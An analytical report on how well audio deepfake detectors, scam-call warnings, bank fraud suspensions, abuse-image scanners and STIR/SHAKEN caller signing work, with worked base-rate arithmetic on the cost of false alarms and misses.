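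Newer codecs, called neural codecs, cause a different problem. They use AI to compress speech into a compact code and rebuild it at the other end, and many voice generators use the same technology to produce their output. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, passed genuine and fake speech through seven of these codecs. One detector's EER on a particular collection rose from 1.01% to an average of 51.2%. It was one of a group of detectors trained with codec-processed speech as examples of fakes, so it had learned to treat the codec itself as a sign of fakery. *AUDDT*, a toolkit for comparing detectors, revealed a similar fault in a widely used model, which often flagged genuine speech as fake when AI software had cleaned it up.

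The jump to 51.2% is one of the worst cases, and other detectors were affected much less. Training on speech from before and after compression again helped. Abdullah and colleagues reduced the average EER under neural codecs to 12.77%, from 28.67% for existing detectors. But if phone networks and messaging apps adopt neural codecs widely, an operator that has not retrained its detector could start flagging many innocent callers.

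### How well people do

Victims cannot rely much on their own hearing to detect a cloned voice. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people gave 35,532 answers on whether English clips were real or fake. The fakes came from 138 systems. Müller and Choong compared the results with those of a similar game from 2021.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
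| Correct on fake speech | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Correct on real speech | 72.7% | 64.1% |

By 2026, players were calling more than a third of real recordings fake. Müller and Choong conclude that people are as good as before at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech, but have become more suspicious of everything. Suspicion alone does not fully explain the results, because it would have led players to catch more fakes, and they caught slightly fewer. They probably also became worse at telling real recordings from fakes, or had harder clips to judge.

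The fakes in 2026 came from more modern systems than those in 2021, and at least some of the real recordings must also have been new, because one of their sources did not exist in 2021. Players chose to take part and were mostly young. The game also showed them fakes that people found difficult more often than easy ones. All this makes the comparison over time less certain than the 2026 results.

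Fakes from commercial generators were the hardest to spot, and players correctly identified only 61.3% of them. Practice helped a little, raising overall accuracy from 67.0% in the first five rounds to 71.0% after fifteen. Native English speakers did no better than others. *Warning* (Mai et al., 2023) found that listeners performed about equally poorly in English and Mandarin.

An in-house detector that ran alongside the game was right 94.5% of the time, far more often than the players, although its accuracy fell to 83.7% on fakes from one family of newer generators. Müller works for both Resemble AI and the Fraunhofer research institute, so he has some commercial interest in detectors outperforming people. But the players' scores do not depend on the detector, and earlier studies found people similarly unreliable.

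A parent on the phone has a harder task than these players, who knew that about half the clips were fake and could replay each one as often as they liked. Growing distrust can also do harm, since a daughter who really has been in an accident may not be able to convince her mother that she is real.

### Whose voices detectors get wrong

A detector with a low average error rate can still have a higher one for some groups of speakers. In tests with *DeepFense*, another toolkit, researchers found severe differences in performance by language, speaker gender and audio quality, even in detectors that performed well overall.

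The evidence is mixed on whether detectors work in languages they were not trained on. *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* reported that detectors built on large speech models still worked well in other languages after training on English fakes alone, but the model tested with *AUDDT* did much worse in languages it had not trained on. One possible reason for the difference is the underlying speech model. *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection* credits the strong results of the best speech models partly to early training in many languages. A high score in the English-only Podonos test therefore does not show that a detector will work for a family that speaks Vietnamese at home.

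Earlier studies disagreed about whether detectors work better for women or for men. Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) offer a good explanation in *What You Train Is What You Get*. They trained 384 detectors on different mixtures of male and female speech, from all-female to all-male, and tested them on 32 kinds of fake speech. For 31 of the 32, detectors made more errors on whichever gender was scarcer in their training data. Balanced data nearly removed the difference for detectors that used a simple representation of the sound's frequencies. It helped much less for detectors built on a large speech model, which had probably picked up the imbalance in its own earlier training.

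The EER gap between men and women was about 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with how much a phone line can reduce detection accuracy. Across a million genuine calls, though, a one-point difference in the false-positive rate means 10,000 more false alarms. Fursule and colleagues report that no threshold adjustment closed the EER gap. This is true by definition, because each group's EER is already measured at the threshold where its two error rates are equal. Using separate thresholds for men and women can bring their false-alarm rates closer together. In the team's earlier work with balanced training data, separate thresholds cut that difference by 54% to 75%. However, an operator would first have to guess each caller's gender, and would still catch fewer fake voices of one gender than of the other.

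There is less evidence about accents. The genuine clips in the Podonos test include English speakers with many accents, but its leaderboard does not report errors by accent. Müller and Choong cite work by Warren and colleagues in which preconceptions about accents misled human listeners. A detector trained mostly on American audiobooks might well make similar mistakes, and a phone company should check for that before turning one on.

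### What to do with a score

Berisha and colleagues argue that a detector's score alone should not determine whether a payment goes through or a caller gets access to an account. They would use detectors for triage, with a high score triggering a second check. Banerjee and colleagues designed a system that can record a suspicious call, challenge the caller or cut the call off. The operator chooses how many false alarms to accept for each response.

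The phone results support this caution, despite the test with only three mistakes in 4,524 clips. A bank cannot safely accept a caller as genuine based on a detector that misses a quarter of fakes played through a loudspeaker. Such a detector also cannot be trusted to cut off calls, because cloned voices are so rare among ordinary calls that even a 1% false-positive rate would make most alarms wrong.

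Triage works only if the second check is more accurate than the first. Müller and Choong suggest passing clips that a detector can't classify with confidence to human reviewers. Since people correctly identified only 61.3% of commercial fakes, human review would often add little. Checking something other than the sound is more useful. A phone that displayed "this voice may be synthetic, call your daughter back" would delay an innocent caller by a minute and might have saved Brightwell $15,000.

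Even a detector that never made a mistake would flag many honest calls, including those from patients who speak through a voice synthesizer, automated reminders from clinics, and AI assistants booking restaurant tables. A phone company that blocked every synthetic voice would cut off all of these calls. Software that looks for a demand for bail money and secrecy would come closer to identifying scams, but it has to analyze what people say to each other.

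## What false alarms cost

A simple calculation shows how few of a phone company's alarms would be correct, and how much harm each false alarm can do before the detector is no longer worth using.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a phone company checks one million calls, and one in 10,000 uses a cloned voice. Its detector wrongly flags 1.5% of genuine calls and misses 5% of cloned ones, the same error rates that Aurigin AI's system had in the second Podonos test. (The one in 10,000 is only an illustration.)

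The detector catches 95 of the 100 cloned calls but also flags about 15,000 of the 999,900 genuine ones. Its precision is therefore about 0.6%, since 95 of the roughly 15,100 flagged calls are cloned.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *m* the miss rate,

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

The first half of the formula is the share of all calls that trigger a correct alarm, and the bracket adds the share that trigger a false one. Catching every clone would barely raise precision, which would still be under 0.7%. To raise it substantially, the company has to inspect riskier calls or mistakenly flag fewer genuine ones.

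A monitoring system could inspect only calls in which someone from an unfamiliar number asks for money. Suppose 10,000 of the million calls fit that description and all 100 cloned calls are among them. The base rate is now one in 100, and the same detector gives 95 correct alarms and about 149 false ones, a precision of 39%. In practice, some cloned calls would fall outside the group, and software would have to analyze what people say to find the calls about money.

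If the company checks every call, half of its alarms will be right only if the false-positive rate is about 0.0095%, or one genuine call in 10,500. At a true rate of 0.0095%, the chance that a detector gets through *n* genuine clips without a false alarm is (1 − 0.000095)^*n*, which drops below 5% only when *n* passes about 31,500. A tester would therefore need about that many genuine clips without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, and the Podonos test has only 2,262 genuine clips.

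### Pricing an alarm

A detector with low precision can still be useful if each false alarm does very little harm. Suppose a successful scam costs the victim $30,000 and one in four correct alarms prevents the loss. Each correct alarm is then worth $7,500 on average, and 95 of them are worth $712,500. Spread over 15,000 false alarms, that is about $47 each. If the average false alarm does less than $47 of harm, the system prevents more harm than it causes, leaving aside the price of running it.

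The break-even point changes with the response and with the calls the company inspects:

| Share of correct alarms that save the $30,000 | Break-even cost per false alarm, 1 call in 10,000 cloned | Break-even cost per false alarm, 1 call in 100 cloned |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (most people ignore the warning) | $9.50 | $960 |
| 25% | $47 | $4,800 |
| 100% (a block that always works) | $190 | $19,200 |

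A warning that takes a minute to read costs perhaps a dollar of somebody's time, so it is easy to justify. Cutting off the call is much harder. Most callers can ring back, but if one in 1,000 wrongly blocked calls came from a hospital and the delay did $200,000 of harm, that alone would average $200 per false alarm. A frozen account can cost its owner several days' income. The same detector can therefore be accurate enough for warnings but not for blocking calls or freezing accounts. Similar arithmetic applies when an AI company suspends a user.

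The average also doesn't show how the errors are spread across callers. A false-positive rate of 1.5% could mean that the detector flags everyone about once in 67 calls, or that it flags the same 1.5% of callers every time. It might flag every call from patients who use voice synthesizers, and blocking those calls would leave them unable to use the phone.

### Phone warnings in South Korea

In January 2025 the South Korean phone company KT launched software that listens to calls on the customer's handset and shows a "Caution" or "Danger" warning if they sound like voice phishing (phone scams). After two months KT announced an accuracy of 90.3%, based on 1,528 alarms, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage*. This appears to be the share of alarms that were correct, which would mean about 1,380 were right and 148 were wrong.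 KT admitted to false alarms on normal calls about bills and payments, and planned to reduce them partly by updating its whitelist of trusted callers. A large utility is probably easier to add to that list than a plumber calling about an unpaid invoice.

Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* quotes a version of the announcement that describes the 1,528 calls as "verifiable", and points out that KT did not say how often it mislabeled legitimate calls. KT can confirm a scam when, for example, the number turns up on a police blacklist. A genuine call from a dentist about an unpaid bill leaves no such record, and the customer has little reason to report the mistake. The alarms KT could verify were therefore probably correct more often than the ones it couldn't. If there had been 5,000 alarms in total, and all the unverified ones were false, precision would have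 been 28%. The 90.3% figure also leaves out scams that triggered no alarm.

KT's estimate of the money saved is generous too. KT confirmed that 392 of the calls came from blacklisted numbers or from people impersonating police or prosecutors. Multiplying 392 by the average loss in a Korean voice-phishing case, about 41 million won (roughly $30,000), gives KT's figure of 16 billion won. This assumes that every one of these calls was a scam that would have succeeded without the warning, and that the warning stopped them all.

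KT reported analyzing 14.6 million calls in the first half of 2025, with 91.6% accuracy and savings of 71 billion won (Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition*). If KT calculated the savings in the same way, they correspond to about 1,700 confirmed scams, or one in 8,400 calls. So a base rate of one in 10,000 is not absurdly low, though KT's figure includes scams with human voices as well as cloned ones.

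If those 1,700 were again about a quarter of all alarms, and 91.6% of all alarms were correct, the software wrongly flagged only one genuine call in 26,000. That would be far better than voice detectors have done in public tests. It is possible because KT's software also analyzes what the caller says, and a stranger who claims to be a prosecutor and asks for a transfer is fairly distinctive. But a large number of unverified false alarms would explain the figures equally well.

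Other companies' announcements leave out the same information. LG Uplus, a rival, detected over 5,500 "manipulated voice calls" within a month of launching its own tool, according to GSMA's *Case Study*. Readers can't tell from a count of alarms alone how many of the callers were criminals.

KT's alarms can now have more serious consequences, because the company arranged to send real-time alerts to K-Bank, which could then suspend withdrawals. KT also signed an agreement with the Korean banks' federation. Financial News' *Detecting Altered Voices with AI* (2025) describes the sequence as detection, account monitoring and then withdrawal blocking. A detector that is good enough for warnings still needs a new test before banks rely on it to block withdrawals.

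### Suspended payments

The most useful real-world figures on false alarms come from banks. The Korea Times' *Voice phishing cases detected by major banks double in 2025* (2026) reports data that South Korea's financial regulator gave to a member of parliament about five major banks. The banks' software flags suspicious transactions, and the banks suspend some of these while they investigate.

| Suspected voice phishing | 2024 | 2025 |
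|---|---|---|
| Transactions flagged | 796,000 | 1.11 million |
| Transactions suspended | 125,000 | 157,000 |
| Confirmed as fraud | 4,343 | 8,760 |
| Confirmed share of suspensions | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| Confirmed share of flags | 0.5% | 0.8% |

In 2025 the banks suspended about 17 other transactions for every one they confirmed as fraud. Some of those 17 may have been unconfirmed frauds, so 5.6% is a minimum for precision. The improvement over 2024 could mean that the software got better or that fraud became more common, because precision rises with the base rate even if the detector stays the same.

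If one correct alarm in four saves $30,000, as assumed earlier, the 2025 suspensions break even when each unconfirmed one costs about $440. Holding an ordinary payment for a few hours should cost much less, though the data do not include how long the suspensions lasted. If the banks had suspended everything their software flagged, the break-even cost would have been about $60. Most of the difference comes from the banks' second look at flagged transactions, after which they let 86% go through.

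### Frozen accounts in Thailand

Thai authorities trace stolen money from account to account to find the "mule" accounts that scammers use to pass it on. This led to a public outcry in September 2025. Daranee Saejoo, an assistant governor of the Bank of Thailand, said victims take about 20 hours on average to report a scam, by which time the criminals have moved and spent the money. "So we have to cast a wide net," she told reporters, according to Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025). The search also caught shopkeepers and market vendors who had unknowingly accepted stolen money.

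Thai banks suspended about 10,000 accounts between September 7 and 11. The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) reports that they then reviewed just over 100 cases and unblocked 11. More than 1,300 people asked a government center for help, but only 300 supplied the necessary information, and officials unblocked accounts for about 10% of them.

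The share of suspensions that were mistakes could be higher or lower than 10%. The banks refused to unblock most accounts because they had a direct link to stolen money, but so does a vendor who sells lunch to a scammer. Innocent people are probably more likely than mules to appeal, though, which would make the share of mistakes lower among all 10,000 accounts than among the appeals. If it was 10%, the authorities were wrongly suspending about 1,000 accounts a week.

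Reports also differ on how severe the measures were. Wisit Wisitsora-at, the senior civil servant at the digital ministry, said the authorities held only the suspicious amount, for at most seven days, and that most of the transactions involved sums much larger than vendors usually handle. But Thai PBS World's *Central bank seeks fix to wrongful freezing of accounts* describes small retailers who could no longer do business and had little or no warning or right of redress. MLex's *Thailand's central bank freezes accounts in fraud crackdown* (2025) reports that some customers were left with negative balances.

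Scammers can also cause such a system to freeze innocent people's accounts. Thairath reports how police explained a freeze that affected Bum Panadda, a Thai public figure. They said scammers first give victims a real organization's account number to win their trust, then persuade them to pay into a personal account. For the most suspicious accounts, banks also freeze the same owner's accounts elsewhere, so a mistake can leave someone with no working account.

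Many people whose accounts were never frozen changed their behavior. Some vendors put up signs refusing transfers, and queues formed at cash machines. The Bank of Thailand later blamed fear of freezes for that month's unusual cash withdrawals and said payments were back to normal by October, according to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026). In a survey by Suan Dusit Poll (2025), 38% of respondents were highly concerned that a bank might freeze their account without their knowledge, and 58% said they checked their transactions more often. About 62% still believed that banks and government agencies could protect innocent people. The damage to trust was therefore limited, but counting only frozen accounts would miss it.

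The authorities responded by speeding up appeals. The Bank of Thailand told banks to release innocent customers' accounts within four hours, or one working day at most, instead of three to seven days. To appeal, account owners call a hotline and give their name, ID number, account number and bank. The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* says reviewers then check whether the account's activity looks normal and whether the owner is on a police or anti-money-laundering watchlist.

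Faster appeals reduce the losses from false alarms even if detection doesn't improve. If a vendor earns $40 in a ten-hour day and can't trade without her account, a seven-day freeze costs her $280 and a four-hour one costs $16. But she has to know about the hotline and get through to it, and someone wrongly named on a watchlist could fail the review for the same reason the bank froze the account. Thairath reported that Thailand has since prepared stricter rules, due to take effect in August 2026, and that officials again warned the rules might affect innocent citizens.

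### Automated reports to the police

When automated systems report people to the police, a false alarm can make an innocent person a suspect. The longest experience with such reports involves images of child sexual abuse. Online platforms scan users' files and messages for these images and report what they find to a US clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC forwards reports about users in other countries to the police there.

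Germany's federal police received 205,728 of these reports in 2024, according to the interior ministry's press release *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2025). Of those, 106,353 (52%) were criminally relevant under German law. The rest averaged about 270 a day. Little had changed by June 2026, when over 500 reports were arriving daily and about half were irrelevant, according to Meister's *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026).

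An irrelevant report isn't always a detector's mistake, since a picture can break a platform's rules without breaking German law. The 52% rate is also far higher than the phone example's 0.6%, and higher than the rate for tips from the public. Stopline's *Jahresbericht* says that about 25% of the reports to Austria's hotline for illegal online content over 27 years concerned material that was illegal. The comparison is rough, because the hotline covers other content under another country's law. Reporting a website also doesn't involve searching anyone's private messages, whereas a scanner's false positive can expose private pictures to strangers, as Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control* warns.

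Precision is high partly because much of the scanning only looks for copies of known images. Analysts confirm that an image shows abuse and compute a short digital fingerprint of it, which the scanner then tries to match. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026) contrasts this with software that tries to recognize new abuse images. Prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia tested such classifiers on seized material and found false-positive rates of 5% to 7%. The classifiers flagged babies in nappies and flowers. The prosecutors had tuned them to miss as little as possible, which makes sense for a suspect's hard drive. The same setting would produce an enormous number of false alarms if it were used to scan everyone's photos.

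Wilde argues that nobody can establish the error rate for new material in advance, because by definition no collection of it exists to test against. This is too strong for false alarms, which reviewers can count in a sample of what the software flags. The argument is better for misses, which reviewers could find only by searching huge numbers of innocent people's pictures. Even companies that already scan may not know how often their scans are wrong. Breyer, a critic of message scanning, notes that Microsoft told the European Commission its data were "insufficient to calculate an error rate".

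A scanner can also identify abuse material correctly but implicate the wrong person, an error that more accurate image recognition would not prevent. In 2024 the North Rhine-Westphalia prosecutors declined to open around 2,300 investigations because criminals had hijacked the accounts and used them to post abuse material. A prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it.

Challenging an error can be harder than the rules suggest. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes a notice in which Germany's federal police accused the hosting company Flokinet of distributing child abuse material and urgently asked it to remove two links. One led to a video of the composer Hans Zimmer at work, the other to a song by a Spanish opera singer. The server had been offline for six months. Flokinet explained this within two hours but had no answer a day later, when journalists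 began asking questions. The police later withdrew the accusation, saying they collect links automatically from criminal platforms and may sometimes pass on lawful ones. Most people accused by mistake could not argue with the police and publish the letter, as a hosting company can.

### Warnings people stop believing

Warnings are cheap enough to show often, but frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore them. Someone who receives five calls a day would get 10,000 calls in about five and a half years. With a 1.5% false-positive rate, she would see a false warning roughly every two weeks, or about 150 before the first call with a cloned voice. By then she would probably dismiss the next warning without reading it. If warnings work one time in twenty instead of one in four, the break-even cost falls from $47 to $9.50.

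The latest version of KT's voice phishing detector gives the customer the reason for each warning. According to 차 (2026), in *KT, AI로 보이스피싱 잡는다…고객보호 브랜드 ‘안심365’ 선봬*, it also analyzes the caller's speaking speed and tone, and keeps the recording on the phone. A reason such as "the caller says he is a prosecutor and wants a transfer" should help, because the customer can easily check it against what she has just heard, which she can't do with a score of 87%. But KT has announced no error rate for this version, and even a correct explanation helps only if the customer reads it.

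Even a correct alarm backed by the police may fail to convince a victim. LG유플러스's *서울경찰청과 공조해 보이스피싱 피해 막았다* (2025) describes a customer in Seoul whose phone had been infected with a malicious app by scammers. A scammer answered whenever the customer dialed an official number, so the usual advice to call back on a known number would have made things worse. When police officers and LG Uplus staff came to the door, the customer thought they were the criminals. The customer and the visitors then went to a police station together, deleted the app and stopped a large transfer just in time.

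A home visit takes far more effort than a message on a screen, so it makes sense only when most alarms are right. LG Uplus looks for phones connected to servers that control malicious apps. Such a connection is much stronger evidence than a suspicious voice, and police verify the results before visiting anyone.

### The cost of missing a fraud

Missed cases ruin lives too. A retired person who loses her savings may never earn them back, while most wrongly flagged callers lose a minute. Many of the German reports also concern real crime. A Bundestag paper counts 89,336 criminally relevant reports in 2023. The number rose by 19% the following year. Holger Münch, the head of the federal police, said that 75% of leads identify a suspect, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*.

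This is a good argument for accepting some false alarms, and arithmetic can help decide how many. Suppose the phone company could choose a stricter threshold, at which the detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of genuine calls but misses 40% of cloned ones. In a million calls, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch 60 clones. The original threshold catches 35 more clones, which is worth $262,500 if a quarter of those alarms work, but it also raises 14,000 more false alarms. It is therefore the better choice only if each false alarm costs less than about $19. That still favors the original threshold if an alarm only triggers a warning, but not if it triggers anything much harsher.

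Dollars are an imperfect measure of these losses, because losing $30,000 hurts a pensioner more than a banker. False alarms also hurt some people more than others. A market vendor whose account is frozen may have no savings to live on. The company or agency that chooses the threshold usually bears neither kind of loss. If it must compensate fraud victims but not customers whose accounts it wrongly freezes, it will freeze too many accounts. If it owes nothing to either group, it has little financial reason to balance the two harms.

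False alarms can also cause misses when people have to check them. The thirteen specialist prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025, over a thousand each, and Wilde describes them as working at capacity. When they investigate the owner of a hijacked account, they have less time for children who are still being abused. Once prosecutors are at capacity, a more sensitive scanner could produce more reports but lead to fewer children being rescued.

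## Whether verifying callers can replace listening to calls

A voice detector can only estimate from the sound of a call whether it is genuine. A phone company can instead check whether the caller has a right to the number on the screen. That question has a definite answer, and answering it doesn't require listening to the conversation. In the United States, phone companies do this with STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for digitally signing calls.

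### How a phone company signs a call

When Sharon Brightwell's real daughter calls from her own phone, her mother's phone company can check the number. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone companies, describes the process:

1. The daughter's phone company creates a small digital token called a PASSporT. It contains her number and a grade, called an attestation, for how well the company knows her and her right to that number. The company signs the token with a private key.
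2. The company puts the token in the "Identity header", part of the message that sets up the call. It adds the web address of a certificate that contains the matching public key.
3. Any companies that carry the call along the way pass the header on.
4. The mother's phone company uses the public key to check the signature. If anyone has altered the number in the token, the check fails.
5. The mother's company combines the result with other data to decide whether to connect, label or block the call.

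Any company that carries the call can read the token, even though the FCC describes the first step as encrypting the information. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) says more accurately that a company "digitally signs" the call. The signature makes any changes to the token detectable. The token also records the time and the number dialed, so a scammer cannot simply copy it onto another call.

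There are three grades:

| Attestation | What the signing company claims | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, knows the customer, and has verified the customer's right to the number | A customer calls from a number the company assigned to her |
| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the right to the number | A business got its numbers from a different company |
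| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B | A call arrives from abroad |

Only an A amounts to a claim that the number is genuine. Many honest calls get a B or C.

How far a signature can be trusted depends on the certificate behind it. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the rules for certificates. The company iconectiv applies those rules and gives approved phone companies a token, separate from the one in each call, that entitles them to certificates. Eleven certification authorities were issuing the certificates in April 2026. Certificates expire, so phone companies have to keep renewing them, and a company that loses its token under STI-GA's rules can no longer sign calls. STI-GA (2026) counts more than 1,900 participating companies and calls the American system by far the largest in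 the world.

### How well it works

TransNexus sells call-signing software and publishes monthly figures from the hundreds of phone companies that use it. In its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025), only 38.0% of calls still had a signature when they arrived. The share rose to 44.4% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* and 54.8% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), the highest TransNexus has recorded. That is fast progress, but nearly half of calls still arrive without a signature to check.

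The average combines very different rates for big and small companies. TNS (2026), a vendor of call-analysis services, found that about 85% of the calls the seven largest US carriers exchanged with other companies were signed in the first half of 2026, compared with around 20% for smaller companies. The rate for smaller companies was 17.5% in 2025, according to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), so they are catching up very slowly.

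TransNexus also estimates how many calls of each grade are robocalls, or automated calls. Its percentages give the following counts for every 10,000 calls that arrived in August 2026.

| Attestation | Calls | Robocall share | Robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,380 | 1.6% | 54 |
| B | 570 | 3.8% | 22 |
| C | 800 | 7.8% | 62 |

(The grades add up to 47.5% of calls, and TransNexus does not explain why this is less than the 54.8% with signatures.)

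A call graded C was almost five times as likely to be a robocall as one graded A. But A-graded calls were so common that they still accounted for 39% of the graded robocalls. Blocking every C-graded call would have stopped 62 robocalls and 738 other calls, or about twelve other calls for each robocall. The grade is therefore useful alongside other evidence, but blocking calls on it alone would be a mistake.

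These figures are also weak evidence about scams like the one against Brightwell. Many robocalls are legal, such as a school's announcement of a snow closure, and the people who called Brightwell talked to her live.

The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of everything they signed, which was lower than the 89.4% in September 2025 but about the same as the share for all graded calls in the table above. A grade from such a company is worthless, but its signature still has some value because it identifies the company. TransNexus therefore recommends that receiving companies track each signer's reputation and rely less on its grades.

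Calls from forged numbers test the grades more directly. TNS found that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls in the first half of 2026 had an A, and all of those grades were wrong. The American Bankers Association analyzed 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and told the FCC that more than half had an A or a B. That figure overstates the errors, because a phone company can correctly give a B to a customer who is using someone else's number, so the number of wrong A grades would be more useful.

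In one of the best-known failures, thousands of New Hampshire voters received robocalls in January 2024 in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Lingo Telecom gave an A rating to 3,978 of these calls, although the number was spoofed. It had relied on its customer's general assurance that it would only use numbers it had a right to. Lingo later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty and check its customers more thoroughly.

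The FCC reports to Congress every three years on whether the technology works. According to the FCC (2024), the 2022 report found the system effective as designed, but with benefits that depend on phone companies applying the standards properly. The FCC's May 2026 proposals cite its 2025 report as acknowledging that many companies give improper grades. These findings are compatible because the cryptography works, but it only proves who made a claim, not that they made it carefully.

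### Why signatures go missing

STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls with internet technology. Older equipment removes the signature partway, even if both the caller and the recipient have modern phones. Because a call can cross several networks, a few old ones can remove many signatures. In a hypothetical case where calls cross three networks, each with a one-in-five chance of using old equipment, only about half of signatures would survive (0.8³ = 51%). Eight of the companies and other groups that commented for the FCC's latest review raised this problem, and five complained about improper A grades, according to TransNexus' summary, *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

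Upgrading is expensive for a small rural phone company. It can also be bad for business, since the FCC suspects that some companies route calls over old equipment to remove the signature. The FCC has proposed giving the remaining older networks two years to upgrade or adopt another form of authentication, according to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*.

An American company that receives a call from abroad usually doesn't know the caller, so the highest rating it can honestly give is a C. The Congressional Research Service cites research suggesting that a significant share of illegal robocalls, and perhaps most, start overseas.

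Investigators' records seem to show the opposite. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies, traces suspicious calls back from one company to the next. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that about half of these traces ended abroad in 2020 and fewer than 10% in 2025. But the group relies on companies to state where they are based. Every month it found 30 or more new companies, most of which claimed to be American, and some had stolen another company's identity. The drop may mean that foreign scammers are calling Americans less, or that they have learned to set up American front companies.

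### Why grades are wrong

Some phone companies cannot easily verify callers even when they try. A business may get its numbers from one phone company and make its calls through another, which cannot easily tell whether the numbers belong to the business. Or a phone company may sell service through a chain of resellers, so that the company signing a call has never dealt with the person making it. The FCC calls this the "knowledge gap". One remedy is a "delegate certificate", which the company that assigned a number can use to prove to another company that the customer has a right to use it.

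Other companies have little reason to be careful, because they earn money for each call they carry and a better grade makes a call more likely to get through. Hackers also exploit honest companies. In about 45 of the 2025 searches, spoofed calls with an A came from a hacked calling system.

STI-GA could stop the worst companies from signing calls by revoking their tokens, but it has mostly revoked tokens over unpaid fees and missing data. In 2025, 99 companies lost their tokens for not paying fees and another 99 for not supplying the revenue data used to set the fees. Only seven lost theirs after the FCC deleted them from its database of approved phone companies. STI-GA told the FCC it had never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative for any reason except unpaid fees or missing data. It did contact some companies about improper grades, and says they corrected the problem.

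The phone industry pays for STI-GA and supplies its board, which may explain its leniency. ZipDX, a telecommunications company that studies robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analyzed. Stricter supervision of a few dozen companies could therefore prevent many illegal calls without anyone inspecting ordinary people's calls.

### The FCC's proposals

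Existing FCC rules require a phone company to take reasonable steps to make sure that the companies sending it calls aren't passing on large amounts of illegal traffic. On May 20, 2026, the FCC proposed replacing this requirement with specific duties to collect and verify information about those "upstream" companies, monitor them, and cut off any that turn out to be bad actors (FCC, 2026).

The proposals would also change how companies sign calls:

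- The FCC would write the three grades into its own rules and ban deliberately wrong ones. A customer's general promise, like the one Lingo accepted, would not justify an A.
- Companies that serve callers directly, including resellers, would have to choose the grade themselves.
- Companies could not accept unsigned calls from one another over modern networks.
- STI-GA would have to vet companies before letting them sign, investigate complaints more actively, and report to the FCC every three months.

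Monitoring phone companies is much less intrusive than monitoring callers. The FCC counted 10,872 companies in its database in April 2026 and 471 million phone connections in mid-2024, or one company for every 43,000 connections. Companies would have to collect details such as the names and addresses of everyone who owns at least 10% of an upstream company, and copies of identity documents for that company's leaders. The FCC acknowledges that collecting sensitive data creates its own risks. It is separately considering stricter identity checks for phone customers, which would affect far more people.

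The FCC already has considerable power over phone companies, because a company it deletes from its database can no longer pass calls to others. In August 2025 it removed 185 companies and then over 1,200 more. A government could misuse this power, for example by shutting down a small company that serves a protest movement. But it would have to cut off all the company's customers at once, in public, and would learn nothing about what they had said. Companies that lose their signing tokens can appeal to the FCC, though none had done so by May 2026.

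The power can also serve more than one aim. On November 19, 2026, the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US phone numbers. *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026) describes the decision as part of a crackdown on both robocalls and Chinese espionage.

The upstream rules were still proposals in July, when the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) suggested further changes to the database. The upstream rules would take effect at least a year after the FCC publishes a final version, and companies would then have six months to check the upstream companies they already deal with. Even if the FCC published final rules at the start of 2027, those checks might not be complete until mid-2028.

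Stricter rules could also cause false alarms that hurt honest callers, even though no detector is involved. A doctor who calls from a personal phone may legitimately display the office number, and a domestic violence shelter may need to hide its own. Convo, which provides video relay calls for Deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls might get a C and that phone companies could then block them or mark them as spam.

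### France and Britain

A French law passed in 2020 requires phone companies to authenticate French numbers and cut off calls that fail, and companies began to apply it in October 2024. In the United States, the receiving company can still connect an unsigned call. The French approach gives companies a stronger reason to sign calls, but an honest caller whose company makes a mistake may not get through.

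Britain's regulator, Ofcom, decided in February 2024 not to require signatures for now. It relies more on blocking calls that arrive from abroad but display a British landline number, since few of them have a good reason to do so. Blocking needs no certificates and is quicker to introduce, but it doesn't stop a scammer who fakes a number from inside the country. Mobile numbers are also harder to block, because a British tourist calling home from Spain legitimately displays one. The home network would have to confirm that the phone is abroad.

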